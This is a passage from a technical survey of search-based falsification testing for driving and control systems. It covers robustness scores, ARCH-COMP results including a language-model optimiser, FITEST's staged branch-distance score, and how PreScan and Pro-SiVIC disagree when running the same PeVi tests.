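|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 29.6 | 29.4 |
| 1 | 11.2 | 28.0 |
| 10 | 0.4 | 27.6 |
| 1,000 | 0.2 | 28.0 |

Breach found almost nothing when the speed was multiplied by 10, a scaling that a careful engineer might choose because it brings the two signals to similar sizes. No input can push this engine past 4,780 rpm, so the engine part of the requirement cannot fail. Larger speed margins made the engine margin the smaller of the two more often, so Breach spent its time on the engine part. Dividing the speed by 100 kept Breach working on the speed instead.

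The best scaling therefore depends on which part can fail, and testers usually run the search to find that out. Likewise, if the engine could never reach 4,500 rpm, trace A would be a more useful test to build on than trace B, regardless of the normalised margins.

The method in the last column avoids comparing the margins. At each step, it picks one part of the requirement and tries to break only that part. It favours the part on which the search has made more progress but sometimes tries the other. Progress is the fraction by which a part's robustness has fallen from its highest value, so the units cancel out and a fall from 1,000 to 500 counts the same as a fall from 10 to 5.

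A requirement of the form "A and B" is broken when either part is false, but "A or B" is broken only when both are false at the same moment. For "A or B", the method therefore scores one part only while the other is false. In the engine example, it would score the speed only while the engine is above 4,000 rpm.

This version handles formulas with two parts. *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report* (Khandait, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) describes a later tool, ForeSee, which searches over the structure of longer formulas. It calculates margins for some parts and uses only true or false for the rest. Another tool in the report, ATheNA, lets engineers add a hand-written score to the robustness. For AT1, this score rewards high throttle and low braking. Even with this score, ATheNA did not break AT1 in any of its ten runs, probably because so few inputs break it.

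### Results from 2025 and 2026

ARCH-COMP is a yearly competition with a category for falsification tools. Each tool gets ten runs per requirement, with up to 1,500 simulations per run. Seven tools took part in 2025. Khandait and colleagues declined to name a winner because the tools differ so much in approach and coverage. No tool found a failure in SB2, one of five new synthetic models.

A tool called FReaK did particularly well on the older benchmarks. It fits a simpler model to a few simulations, calculates which input has the lowest robustness in that model, and tries that input on the original model. If the requirement still holds, FReaK refits the simpler model and repeats.

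In September 2026, Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues replaced the optimiser with a language model, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. The prompt contains the formula, the names of the signals, and up to ten recent inputs with their robustness and some of the resulting output. The model replies with the next input to simulate. It ranked first, including two ties, on 14 of 21 requirements when compared with the 2025 entrants. These are five of the gearbox requirements, with the number of successful runs out of ten and the average number of simulations in those runs:

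| Requirement | Random | FReaK | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed under 120 for 20 s | 0 | 10 (4.8) | 10 (1.0) |
| Engine under 4,750 rpm for 10 s | 10 (7.6) | 10 (2.1) | 10 (1.0) |
| If the engine stays under 3,000 rpm for 30 s, speed stays under 50 for the first 8 s | 10 (251.3) | 10 (6.2) | 10 (4.7) |
| After a change into first gear, stay there for 2.5 s | 1 (923.0) | 10 (8.7) | 0 |
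| After a change into fourth gear, stay there for 2.5 s | 3 (932.0) | 10 (2.4) | 0 |

The language model had only 100 simulations per run, so its success rates might have been higher with the full 1,500.

On six of the 21 requirements, it succeeded with its first input in every run, before it had received any score. Robustness therefore confirmed those failures but did not guide the search to them. A comparison using a smaller model, GPT-5-nano, suggests that the formula and the signal names did. GPT-5-nano needed an average of 1.4 simulations to break AT1 and succeeded in every run when given both, but needed 25.2 and failed in one run of ten when given neither. Words like "throttle", "brake" and "speed" are enough to suggest applying full throttle. The benchmark has also been public for more than a decade, so it may have been in the models' training data.

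The two gear requirements in the table cause the same problem as flags, because gears are whole numbers and the robustness stays at fixed levels such as 0.5. FReaK broke both requirements easily, so the flat score hinders some methods more than others.

Fewer simulations do not always make a search faster. GPT-5-mini took an average of 82 seconds per step on the gearbox, including the simulation. Using it makes little sense when simulations run quickly, but more sense when they take hours.

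### Emergency braking with a classifier in the loop

With cameras, there are many more possible inputs to search. In *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017) tested a simulated car with automatic emergency braking as it approached a stationary car. Radar measures the distance up to 30 m. Beyond that, the system relies on a neural network that classifies camera images to detect whether a car is ahead. The requirement is that the distance always stays above zero, so the robustness is the smallest distance during the run.

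A scenario consists of a starting speed of up to 40 mph, a starting distance of up to 60 m, and a picture. Each picture has 1.8 million colour values, each with 256 levels, which gives far too many combinations to search directly. Many wrong classifications also don't affect whether the car crashes. Dreossi and colleagues therefore split the search into three steps.

To find where a classification mistake would matter, Dreossi and colleagues replace the classifier with one that is always right, then with one that is always wrong. Neither needs an image, so only speed and distance vary, and a standard falsification tool can map which combinations end in a crash. The search excludes combinations that crash even with perfect classification or are safe even when every classification is wrong. It continues only with those that are safe with the perfect classifier and crash with the wrong one,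 which they call the region of uncertainty.

To find pictures that cause a mistake, they generated images of a car on a desert road, varying the car's sideways position, its distance and the brightness. They tried 1,000 evenly spread combinations on AlexNet, a well-known image classifier, and interpolated between the results to map where it fails to see the car. On 300 further pictures, the map's predictions did not match AlexNet's output about 9% of the time. AlexNet tended to recognise cars in either lane and miss cars in the middle of the road.

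The distance appears in both the scenario and the picture, so the two can be matched. The final step simulates the whole braking system, including the real classifier, on pictures the classifier is likely to get wrong.

Here are six of the results:

| Starting speed | Starting distance | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 40 m | −24.60 |
| 27 mph | 45 m | −23.86 |
| 31 mph | 56 m | −24.38 |
| 24 mph | 35 m | 7.40 |
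| 25 mph | 45 m | 7.67 |
| 28 mph | 50 m | 9.93 |

The classifier missed the car in all six cases, but only the first three ended in a crash. To check that the mistake caused the crash, Dreossi and colleagues moved the car sideways in two of the crash pictures, to a position where AlexNet would recognise it. With speed and distance unchanged, the robustness rose from −23.86 to 9.09 in one case and from −24.38 to 12.41 in the other.

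They also tested Inception-v3, a more accurate classifier, and found an isolated mistake among pictures it otherwise classified correctly. In that picture the car was less than 5 m away, where the braking system uses radar, so the mistake did not affect braking. A search that scored pictures only by whether they fooled the classifier would have counted this one as a success.

The robustness values are a rough guide. At 25 mph, the car stops 7.67 m short when it starts from 45 m, but starting 5 m closer gives a value of −24.60. The drop is so sharp that the score would give little indication of a nearby crash to a search that only followed it downwards. The size of the negative values is also hard to interpret. Taken literally, −24.60 puts the car almost 25 m beyond the point of contact, presumably because the simulation lets it drive through the obstacle, and this distance is a poor measure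 of how hard the impact was.

In another test, a car in a driving simulator had to brake for cows. Its image classifier was right on 95% of its validation images, but the analysis found a cluster of pictures in which the classifier missed the cow, and most of those tried in simulation led to a collision. The approach cannot show that no failures remain, because it samples both the scenarios and the pictures. The pictures also vary in only three ways, and real cars combine several sensors.

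### What a negative value proves

Under the rules for computing robustness, a negative value means that the recording breaks the formula, much as a branch distance of zero means that the program took the branch. If the search uses the requirement's robustness as its fitness function, any recording with a negative score also fails the oracle.

The guarantee covers the recording, so it depends on how the tool makes and reads that recording. Khandait and colleagues rechecked the failures that the 2025 entrants reported and could not confirm all of them. One tool, FalCAuN, samples the signals at intervals and can miss what happens in between. If a requirement says that an event must eventually happen, the tool may report a failure even though the event happened between two samples. In another case, the tool rounded a throttle angle just below the permitted limit of 61.2 degrees to exactly 61.2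 during export, which made a valid test look invalid.

Even a confirmed violation shows only that the system broke the requirement as written. The input that breaks AT1 is full throttle with no braking, which is what a driver does to go fast, and the result doesn't indicate a fault in the gearbox. The near miss at 119.6 passes, although the car exceeds 120 just after the 20 seconds end, when any danger from that speed would be the same.

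The "if" in a requirement needs similar care. One requirement in the table of results limits the car's speed if the engine stays under 3,000 rpm for 30 seconds. A car whose engine briefly exceeds 3,000 rpm meets that requirement at any speed.

Many of the benchmark's limits were also set to make searches easier or harder. Zhang and colleagues turned 11 requirements into 60 by changing a constant in each. Lidén Eddeland, Donzé and colleagues (2020) based the requirements in *Industrial Temporal Logic Specifications* on those at Volvo Cars, but had to alter them and rewrite them for the gearbox model because the originals are proprietary. Results on these benchmarks are therefore better evidence about search tools than about the safety of any car.

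Engineers can also make mistakes when writing the formula, since few of them use temporal logic every day. *DeepSTL* (He, Bartocci and colleagues, 2021) addresses this by translating English requirements into STL automatically. If the English requirement has a badly chosen limit or time window, a faithful translation keeps it, and a search will find violations of it just as efficiently.

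## Driving features that override one another: branch distance inside a self-driving system

Carmakers often build driving functions such as cruise control and emergency braking as separate units, called features, and combine them later. Features that work well alone can still fail when combined. For example, cruise control may speed up to follow the car ahead just as another feature brakes for a pedestrian. *Testing Autonomous Cars for Feature Interaction Failures using Many-Objective Search* (Ben Abdessalem, Panichella and colleagues, 2018) presents FITEST, a method that searches for such failures. Part of FITEST's score is the ordinary branch distance, calculated on code inside the car.

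### Four features and one set of rules

The system under test was SafeDrive, from the automotive supplier IEE in Luxembourg. It has four features: cruise control, traffic sign recognition, pedestrian protection, and emergency braking for other obstacles. At every time step, each feature sends its own commands, and a block of rule code selects which ones reach the brakes, throttle and steering.

IEE kept SafeDrive's rules confidential, but a later study by the same group, Ben Abdessalem, Panichella and colleagues (2020), in *Automated Repair of Feature Interaction Failures in Automated Driving Systems*, gives simplified examples of such rules. Three of them are:

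- If the time to collision is below a limit, and the car has detected a pedestrian closer than a second limit, pedestrian protection takes control.
- If the car is slower than the car ahead, cruise control takes control.
- If the car is over the speed limit and near the sign, traffic sign recognition takes control.

A limit in one of these rules can be wrong, so that pedestrian protection takes over too late to stop the car. The rules can also be in the wrong order. If the code checks the cruise control rule before the speed limit rule, the car may follow a fast driver past the speed limit, because the code never gets to the second rule.

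Each scenario contains the SafeDrive car, a car ahead, one pedestrian and one traffic sign. The search varies their positions, the speeds of the cars and the pedestrian, the pedestrian's direction, and the density of the fog.

### Three distances in sequence

FITEST looks for a particular kind of failure, in which the rule code replaces a feature's command with a less safe one and the car breaks the safety requirement that this feature is responsible for. The score combines three distances:

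- B is the distance to taking a chosen branch of the rule code, calculated from approach level and branch distance.
- O is the distance to an unsafe override. For the brakes, it is the final braking command minus the feature's own command, or 0 if the final command is not the stronger one. For the throttle, the subtraction is the other way round.
- F is the distance to breaking the requirement, such as the gap in metres between the car and the pedestrian.

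The method normalises each distance with d/(d + 1), the function that Arcuri recommended, and then applies one of three formulas at each time step:

```
branch not taken:                  score = B + 1 + 1
branch taken, no unsafe override:  score = O + 1
branch taken, unsafe override:     score = F
```

A test's score is its lowest value at any time step. A normalised distance is always below 1, so the first formula gives a score between 2 and 3, the second between 1 and 2, and the third below 1. A test that has completed a stage therefore always scores better than one that has not. Approach level ensures the same ordering for nested conditions.

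Suppose the chosen branch gives control to cruise control, and the requirement is not to hit the pedestrian. Here are four invented tests:

| Test | B | O | F | Plain sum | FITEST score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P: the car is 4 km/h too fast for the cruise control rule, and passes 0.5 m from the pedestrian | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 1.29 | 2.45 |
| Q: cruise control takes over and brakes harder than pedestrian protection asks, 20 m away | 0 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 1.92 | 1.97 |
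| R: cruise control accelerates while pedestrian protection asks for hard braking, 20 m away | 0 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| S: as R, but the car hits the pedestrian | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A plain sum would rank P above Q because of the near miss. But cruise control was not in charge in P, so the near miss gives no information about the branch the search is testing. FITEST ranks Q higher, and small changes to Q can then lead to R and S.

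### Where the formulas miss their target

The override distance leaves out the constant K, which keeps a branch distance above zero until the condition is true. When the rule code passes on the feature's own command, the two commands are equal and O is 0, as if an unsafe override had happened. The second stage therefore lets through the failures it was meant to exclude, those in which the responsible feature was in full control. Ben Abdessalem's doctoral thesis, *Effective Testing Of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2019), repeats the formula unchanged.

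Adding K would cause a different problem, because the score measures the override and the broken requirement at the same time step. Suppose cruise control overrides pedestrian protection for one second, and pedestrian protection then brakes fully, but too late. Nothing is overriding it at the moment of impact. If the pedestrian was 20 m away during the override, this test would score about 0.95 with K added. That is no better than test R, even though this test ends in a collision. A better rule would count an override at any time before the failure.

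Two of the five requirement distances also fit their requirements poorly. For keeping a safe gap to the car ahead, F is the absolute difference between the actual gap and the safe one. If the safe gap is 20 m, a car following at 5 m gets the same value as one at 35 m, and a car at exactly 20 m gets 0, the value for a failure. For stop signs, IEE's engineers counted a violation if the car never dropped below 5 km/h after detecting the sign. The formula gives 0 at any time step above that speed, so a car that detects the sign at 40 km/h is scored as failing even if it then stops correctly. In temporal logic, the requirement is an "eventually" property, but the formula encodes it as "always".

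A separate check keeps these errors from inflating the number of reported failures. A test reveals a feature interaction failure only if the full system breaks the requirement and the responsible feature, running alone in the same scenario, does not. The car that stops correctly at the sign scores 0 in both runs, so the check rejects that test. The errors can still make the search miss failures, because it stops working on a goal once a test scores 0.

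### One test for each goal

FITEST has a separate goal for every combination of a branch and a requirement, so rule code with 20 branches and five requirements would have 100 goals. NSGA-II, the algorithm from the parking example, looks for good compromises between scores, but a test that comes halfway to two failures does not reveal either one.

FITEST instead adapts MOSA, an algorithm for testing ordinary programs. FITEST starts with as many scenarios as goals, chosen to be far apart, and creates new ones by crossover and mutation. If a new scenario is impossible, for example because the car that should be ahead is behind, FITEST redraws the values that cause the problem. Any scenario that scores 0 on a goal goes into an archive, and the search drops that goal. For each remaining goal, the search keeps only the scenario with the best score. One scenario may be the best for several goals,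 so the population tends to shrink.

This reduces the number of simulations, which take up to a few minutes each. In a preliminary trial, MOSA with its usual population of 50 took more than 24 hours to complete ten generations.

### What the search found

IEE's engineers had written two alternative sets of rules for the same four features, each meant to resolve the conflicts they knew about. Ben Abdessalem and colleagues tested both versions with the full score and with two simpler ones. They ran each combination 20 times for up to 12 hours, a total budget of 1,440 hours. These are the average numbers of feature interaction failures per run:

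| Score | SafeDrive1 | SafeDrive2 |
|---|---|---|
| Branch distance only | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| Branch distance, then distance to breaking a requirement | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| All three distances | 5.9 | 7.2 |

The full score was not significantly better in the first two hours, but it was from the third hour on. All three searches had levelled off by about ten hours.

Every run of every search took all the branches in the rule code, yet one search found an average of 0.4 failures and another found 5.9 on the same code. The comparison with branch distance alone is slightly unfair, because that search has fewer goals and, under the stated stopping rule, ends once it has taken every branch. The search in the middle row is a better baseline because it has the same number of goals as the full score and leaves out only the override stage. The full score still found more than two and a half times as many failures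 as that baseline.

One likely reason is that, without the override stage, a collision caused by a fault inside one feature can complete a goal in the archive. The search then stops looking for an interaction failure for that goal.

All three searches used the same algorithm, so the experiment compares scores and gives no evidence that FITEST's algorithm is better than others. The experiment also did not include random search, which did nearly as well as a genetic algorithm on many Java classes.

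The researchers picked four of the failures at random and showed them to IEE's engineers in two meetings. For each, the engineers watched a video of the full system failing and another of the responsible feature handling the same scenario alone. They agreed that feature interactions caused all four failures, said they had not known about these failures, and found ways to change the rules to prevent them. This is good evidence that the search finds real faults, though in early design models rather than finished software. The engineers' reported conclusions do not cover how dangerous the failures were.

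In the 2020 study, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues give more weight to severe failures when repairing the rules automatically. They note that hitting a pedestrian at under 10 km/h is less serious than hitting one at a higher speed. But their formula for pedestrians uses only distance, and the simulation stops as soon as the distance falls to the permitted minimum, so a slow car and a fast one can get nearly the same severity. The repaired rules passed every test in the suite, and the repair took five hours on average for one system and eleven for the other.

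### Why branch distance works here

The rule code is an ordinary program. Many of its conditions compare numbers, such as a time to collision with a limit, so how close a test comes to meeting a condition can guide the search. Each branch also matters to the driver because it gives a particular feature control of the car. The override distance is itself a branch distance, for the condition that the feature commands more braking than the car applies.

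The neural networks that process camera images have nothing comparable. A typical network does the same sequence of multiplications and additions for every picture. An engineer could treat the switching of its units on and off as millions of small branches, but no single branch corresponds to missing a pedestrian.

The flag problem appears where the two parts meet. The first sample rule depends on whether the car has detected a pedestrian, which is either true or false. Testability transformation cannot remove this flag, because a network computes it and there is no simple condition to substitute. The FITEST searches still covered every branch, perhaps because each scenario contained a pedestrian and a sign to detect.

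### Aiming at one module

Larger driving systems are often chains of modules. Perception detects objects, prediction estimates where they will go, planning chooses a path, and control steers the car along it.

Some planners still contain a lot of rule code. *SafePlanner* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2026) tests the planner in Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system. This planner classifies each moment as one of 14 scenes, such as following a lane or waiting at a stop sign. Kim and colleagues identified the possible changes between scenes from the code and built tests around 30 of them. In 20,635 tests, they found 520 failures, which they traced to 15 causes.

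One cause was a deadlock at stop signs. Apollo stops the car by placing an imaginary wall in front of it, and only the stop-sign scene can remove the wall. If the system recalculates the route after the front of the car has crossed the line, the planner switches to lane following, the wall stays in place, and the car never moves again.

The fitness function would not have led the search there, because it is a weighted sum of average distance to another vehicle, average distance from the lane centre and average heading error, none of which measures how close the car is to a deadlock. The choice of scene changes probably explains most of the search's success. The tests covered 63.22% of the planner's decisions, and a branch distance could help reach some of the rest. As with the Autoware parking tests, most of the failures were not crashes. Of the 520 failures, 407 fall under causes that involve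 only a stuck car or a failed mission, although those 407 include 54 failures to make an emergency stop.

When a module has no useful branches, a search can score its errors instead. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *MoDitector*, did this for Pylot, another modular system. For perception, the error is how badly the detected outlines of objects match the true ones in the simulator. For planning, it is the number of points at which the planned path runs into a predicted object. The score for a chosen module is:

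score = (its errors − average errors of the other modules) − smallest distance to another object

The search maximises this score, adding up errors over a short period at the end of the run. It counts a collision only if the chosen module made errors above a set tolerance in that period and the others did not. Over all four modules, it found an average of 216.7 such collisions, compared with 79.0 for the best existing method.

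The score includes the smallest distance because most module errors are harmless. When Wang and colleagues added small errors to one module's output in 100 normal scenarios, no more than 3% on average ended in failure. Even large errors caused failures in only 19% to 45% of scenarios, depending on the module.

Unlike FITEST, this method adds all its terms together without normalising them. A perception error is at most 1 at any time step, while a planning error is a count that can be much larger. A search aimed at perception may therefore put much of its effort into reducing planning errors.

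The rule for assigning blame also excludes many crashes. It excludes 190 of the 265 collisions found by one earlier method, typically because several modules had made errors. Those crashes are harder to debug but just as harmful. *Bug2Scenario* (2026) also filters by cause. It creates variations of a known failure and keeps only those that fail for the same reason.

### When a network replaces the rules

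Even a modular system can plan without rule code. *FaultGene* (2026) tested one whose planner is a small neural network. A search can still measure errors at the boundaries between modules in such a system, but the planner has no rule branches to target.

End-to-end systems remove the boundaries too. *EvoEye* (Cheng, Briand and Xie, 2026) describes them as using a single model to turn sensor data into driving actions or a path. This leaves no rule code for the first stage of the FITEST score to measure and no separate commands for the second to compare. Only the distance to breaking a requirement can still be calculated, because it depends solely on the simulator's record of where everything went. If a manufacturer kept a separate emergency brake alongside the network, some software would still have to choose between their commands, and the first two stages could be applied to that software.

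Searches can still find failures in end-to-end systems. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) reports 115 new collisions in 1,079 tests of the end-to-end model TransFuser and 176 in 1,307 tests of another, InterFuser, all from scenarios that had previously produced no failure. Side collisions were the most common type and frontal collisions the least common. End-to-end systems allow no equivalent of IEE's second video, in which the responsible feature handles the same scenario alone, because a single network has no feature to run separately.

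Cheng and colleagues instead train a monitor to predict collisions from the messages between Apollo's modules, then search for scenarios in which its predictions are wrong. They argue that a search for collisions alone may keep returning to regions where crashes are already known. But their method needs messages between modules, so it does not transfer directly to a single network.

Cavaleri, Gambi and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles*, point out that tests of a single self-driving car miss critical behaviour that emerges only when several such cars meet. Two cars that each drive well alone can interfere with each other, much as two features can, but they usually share no rule code from which to calculate a branch distance.

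## A pedestrian warning system: when simulators disagree about what failed

When a driving system has no rule code to measure, a search depends on distances and times recorded by the simulator, and another simulator may record the same drive differently. Borg and colleagues measured how much this matters for PeVi, a system from the supplier IEE that warns drivers of pedestrians. They ran the same search in two commercial simulators, then ran each simulator's tests in the other, where many of the failures did not recur.

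### Three scores that leave out the warning

PeVi is most useful in the dark and in bad weather. It divides the space in front of the car into a red, an orange and a yellow area. When it detects a person or an animal in one of them, it shows an alert in that area's colour. The red area lies directly ahead of the car and is 60 to 168 m long, depending on the car's speed. A sensor measures the positions and speeds of objects in or near the red area. If the time to collision with an object falls below a limit, the camera software checks whether the object is a pedestrian. If so, PeVi warns the driver but does not brake.

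Ben Abdessalem described each scenario with five numbers: the car's speed (3.5 to 90 km/h), the pedestrian's speed (3.5 to 18 km/h), the pedestrian's walking direction, and two coordinates for where the pedestrian starts. Both speeds stay constant during the run. PeVi's requirement, to give the right alert in any weather and on any type of road, was too broad to guide a search. IEE's engineers narrowed it by pointing out that a missed pedestrian matters more when the pedestrian is close and a collision is likely. That led to three scores, and the search tries to make all of them small:

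- the minimum distance between the car and the pedestrian
- the minimum distance between the red area and the pedestrian, which is 0 if the pedestrian enters it
- the minimum time to collision

Ben Abdessalem kept the scores separate because some are in metres and others in seconds, and because the engineers wanted to see different dangerous combinations, such as a pedestrian at the edge of the camera's view.

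None of the three scores measures whether PeVi detects the pedestrian. Two are distances, which PeVi's warning cannot affect because PeVi doesn't brake and both speeds are constant. The third, the time to collision, does depend on the sensor. But according to Borg and colleagues, it is 4 s if the sensor never detects the pedestrian, the same as for a pedestrian who stays far away. A search for short times therefore gives a bad score to a test in which the sensor misses someone.

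The search looks for near-collisions. Borg and colleagues call a scenario critical if the car comes within 1 m of the pedestrian or the time to collision drops to 0.5 s. A separate check determines whether PeVi detected the pedestrian. If it did not, the critical scenario is also a safety violation.

### NSGA-II on a small budget

A PeVi simulation took about two minutes, and the original study set a limit of 150 minutes per search in consultation with the supplier. That allowed about 75 simulations, or only about seven generations of NSGA-II with a population of ten, but NSGA-II still did better than random search.

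The ten scenarios it returns are compromises between the three scores. One might have a slow car brushing past a pedestrian, and another might have a fast car heading for someone still a few metres away.

A surrogate model can let a search try more tests in the same computing time. It is an approximation, usually learned from earlier runs, that predicts a test's score or outcome with less computation than the full simulation. *Reflections on Surrogate-Assisted Search-Based Testing* reviews 14 papers that use surrogates. Eight use the surrogate to calculate fitness, three to decide where to generate new tests, and three to select tests.

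For PeVi, Ben Abdessalem trained a neural network to predict each of the three scores, along with a margin of error. Suppose the network predicts a minimum distance of 6 m with a margin of 2 m at 95% confidence, so the true distance is probably between 4 and 8 m. The search drops the test without simulating it if enough other tests would rank higher even at the optimistic estimate of 4 m. There is a 2.5% chance that the true distance is below 4 m, in which case the search may have dropped a good test. Ben Abdessalem proves that the search selects the same tests from a given set as ordinary NSGA-II does, as long as no true value is better than its optimistic estimate.

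However, the networks first had to learn from 1,000 simulated scenarios. At two minutes each, these take about 33 hours, as long as 13 complete searches. The surrogate therefore saves time overall only if testers reuse it many times.

### Steering the search with decision trees

NSGAII-DT uses a decision tree as a surrogate to decide where to search. After some generations of NSGA-II, it trains the tree on the tests run so far. The tree sorts the tests into groups through a series of questions about their inputs, such as "is the car faster than 60 km/h?" and "does the pedestrian start less than 30 m away?". Some groups contain mostly critical tests, and each of these defines a region of the input space. The algorithm runs NSGA-II inside those regions, then builds a new tree from all the tests and repeats.

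Ben Abdessalem and colleagues first tried this on an automated emergency braking system, where the search also varied the weather and the shape of the road. One of their scores there was how certain the system was that it had detected a pedestrian. The search maximised it, because the engineers wanted cases in which the system detected the pedestrian and still failed to stop. *Reflections* repeated the comparison on the valet parking system described earlier, with these numbers of distinct failures:

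| System | Time per search | NSGA-II | NSGAII-DT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking | 24 hours | 411 | 731 |
| Valet parking | 5 hours | 639 | 1,733 |

The decision trees multiplied the number of distinct failures found by 1.8 in the original study and 2.7 in the repeat. Both studies counted two failures as distinct if any input value differed, so moving the pedestrian by a centimetre could add another failure to the count. *Reflections* itself points out this weakness.

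Other advantages did not carry over. In the original study, NSGAII-DT's best tests were much more evenly spread than NSGA-II's, but in the repeat there was almost no difference. NSGAII-DT also began with a lead in hypervolume, which measures how much of the space of possible scores the best tests cover, but NSGA-II caught up by the end of the five hours. *Reflections* suggests that the measure of spread may be misleading here, because the size of NSGAII-DT's population changes during the search.

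A decision tree also gives engineers a readable description of when a system fails, which they can use to look for the cause. Borg and colleagues used such trees to check whether two simulators lead to the same diagnosis.

### The same tests in a second simulator

The original PeVi study used PreScan, a simulator now owned by Siemens. Borg and colleagues moved the search and PeVi to ESI's simulator, Pro-SiVIC, with help from the original study's lead developer during a two-month visit. To keep the two setups as similar as possible, they left PeVi unchanged and reduced the scene to a straight road without buildings or shadows. However, the PreScan pedestrian is a man who swings his arms, while the Pro-SiVIC pedestrian is a woman who pumps hers like a sprinter. Pro-SiVIC also has mountains on the horizon and a dirt strip beside the road.

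They ran the search 40 times in each simulator, which gave 400 scenarios from each. The totals looked very similar:

| | PreScan | Pro-SiVIC |
|---|---|---|
| Critical scenarios | 400 | 400 |
| Collisions | 396 | 345 |
| Pedestrian missed | 229 | 236 |
| Pedestrian detected | 171 | 164 |

All 800 scenarios were critical, so the search succeeded by its own scores. In about four in ten, however, PeVi detected the pedestrian. The car still hit the pedestrian each time, because the simulation has no driver to react to the warning. An engineer would need the time between the warning and the impact to judge whether a real driver could have stopped, and that time is not one of the three scores.

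Borg and colleagues then ran each set of 400 in the other simulator:

| Original result | Missed in the other | Critical but detected | No longer critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| PreScan, missed (229) | 78 | 45 | 106 |
| PreScan, detected (171) | 38 | 114 | 19 |
| Pro-SiVIC, missed (236) | 212 | 0 | 24 |
| Pro-SiVIC, detected (164) | 0 | 64 | 100 |

In total, 208 of the 400 PreScan scenarios changed category, as did 124 of those from Pro-SiVIC. Only 34% of the failures found in PreScan recurred in Pro-SiVIC, while 90% of those found in Pro-SiVIC recurred in PreScan. A team with only PreScan would have reported mostly failures that Pro-SiVIC does not reproduce. The study has no real-world result to compare either simulator with, so these figures don't show which one is better.

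The diagnoses differed too. The PreScan tree linked most of the missed pedestrians to car speeds above 68 km/h, while the Pro-SiVIC tree linked them mainly to the pedestrian's direction and speed. NSGAII-DT would probably have searched in different places depending on the simulator. In both simulators, PeVi missed the pedestrian in every generated scenario with the car at 72 km/h or more, but this was the only pattern that held in both.

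The three scores did not transfer equally well. When Borg and colleagues moved the PreScan scenarios to Pro-SiVIC, the distance to the red area changed by at least 1 m in 48 of the 400 scenarios. The distance to the car changed by at least 4 m in 62, which is surprising because the car and the pedestrian each move at a constant speed. The time to collision changed by at least 3.5 s in one direction in 118 scenarios and by more than 3.5 s in the other direction in 195. Changes that large come mainly from the 4 s default, when one simulator's sensor detects the pedestrian and the other's does not.

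Borg and colleagues concluded that testers should use more than one simulator and rely mainly on results that hold in all of them. They also recommended choosing scores that depend as little as possible on a simulator's internals, especially its sensor models. They expect that dropping time to collision would make the results more consistent.

The second recommendation has a drawback. The two distances transfer better partly because they leave out perception, which is PeVi's purpose. A search using only those distances would produce the same kind of tests for a car without PeVi. It would be better to keep a score that depends on detection and check its value in both simulators.

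### The same test twice

A single simulator can also give different results when it reruns the same test. Pro-SiVIC sends PeVi a data message every 40 ms, but the PeVi model was too slow to receive them all, so about one in five was lost. A lost message might contain the moment of smallest distance. Borg and colleagues ran each Pro-SiVIC scenario 20 times and used the most common value, which they found removed the effect.

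A test is flaky if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails although nothing has changed. Sorokin and colleagues, in their work on simulator ensembles, cite a study by Amini and colleagues that found flaky tests to be common across several driving simulators and systems. Possible causes include timing and synchronisation between the simulator and the driving software. Amini and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise a flaky test from a few runs, which avoids repeating every test many times.

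Sorokin and colleagues also measured how much results vary between runs, by running three lane-keeping systems ten times on each of 16 roads in three simulators. The car's greatest distance from the lane centre varied by less than 0.7 m between runs, and no run failed. They considered this variation low, and it wouldn't change the result for a car that stays near the middle of its lane. But their oracle fails a run at 2.2 m, so a test that scores 1.9 m once could easily fail the next time. A search produces many such borderline tests because it keeps pushing the score towards the limit.

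### Requiring simulators to agree

Sorokin and colleagues' remedy, MultiSim, runs every test in two simulators during the search. Each test gets four scores: the car's greatest distance from the lane centre in each simulator, the difference between those two distances, and how much the road differs from roads already tried. The search looks for roads where the car strays far from the centre in both simulators, and by similar amounts. A test counts as a failure only if it fails in both.

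To check the results, they ran a sample of the failures five times each in a third simulator and counted a failure as valid if it recurred every time. On average, 70% of MultiSim's failures were valid, compared with 47% for a search in one simulator. An earlier method that searches in two simulators separately and merges the results reached 65%.

Part of this gain comes from how the study counts failures. A failure is valid only if it occurs in all three simulators, and MultiSim has already checked two of them when it reports a failure, while a single-simulator search has checked one. The number of valid failures found in the same time is a fairer comparison, and by that measure the results are mixed. For DAVE-2, a convolutional network that steers from camera images, searching in the Udacity simulator alone found about as many valid failures as the best pair. For TCP, a network that also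 receives the planned path, two of the three pairs found clearly more than any single simulator.

The share of failures that were valid depended heavily on which simulators were paired. With BeamNG and Donkey, 99% of the DAVE-2 failures were valid, but only about a quarter of the TCP failures were. With BeamNG and Udacity, the rates were 55% for DAVE-2 and 80% for TCP. Sorokin and colleagues suggest that the simulators in the first pair differ mainly in physics and those in the second in how the road looks to the camera, so each pair exposes different weaknesses. A tester would have to know what kind of fault to expect to choose the right pair.

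They also trained a classifier to predict which tests the simulators would disagree on, so that MultiSim could skip them. For TCP, this raised the average number of valid failures from 4.1 to 8.3. For the other two systems, the number barely changed. The skipped tests tended to lie on the border between roads that pass and roads that fail.

A failure that occurs in several simulators is less likely to be a quirk of one, but a failure that occurs in only one may still be real. If only one simulator models the glare of a low sun, a car that leaves the road because of glare will fail only in that simulator, and MultiSim will discard the test.

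### SimFusion: predicting when the fast simulator will do

*SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) instead used disagreement between simulators to save time. It pairs a detailed, slow simulator with a simple, fast one and treats the slow one as correct. The fast one skips the simulated sensors, gives the driving software the exact positions of obstacles, and simplifies how the car moves.

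The tests covered two open-source systems. Autoware Mini had to brake for a pedestrian in one type of scenario and react to a car cutting in front of it in another. FrenetiX had to change lanes on a busy motorway. Across the 592 scenarios run in both simulators, the simulators' verdicts agreed in 78.5% of cases for Autoware Mini and 62.3% for FrenetiX.

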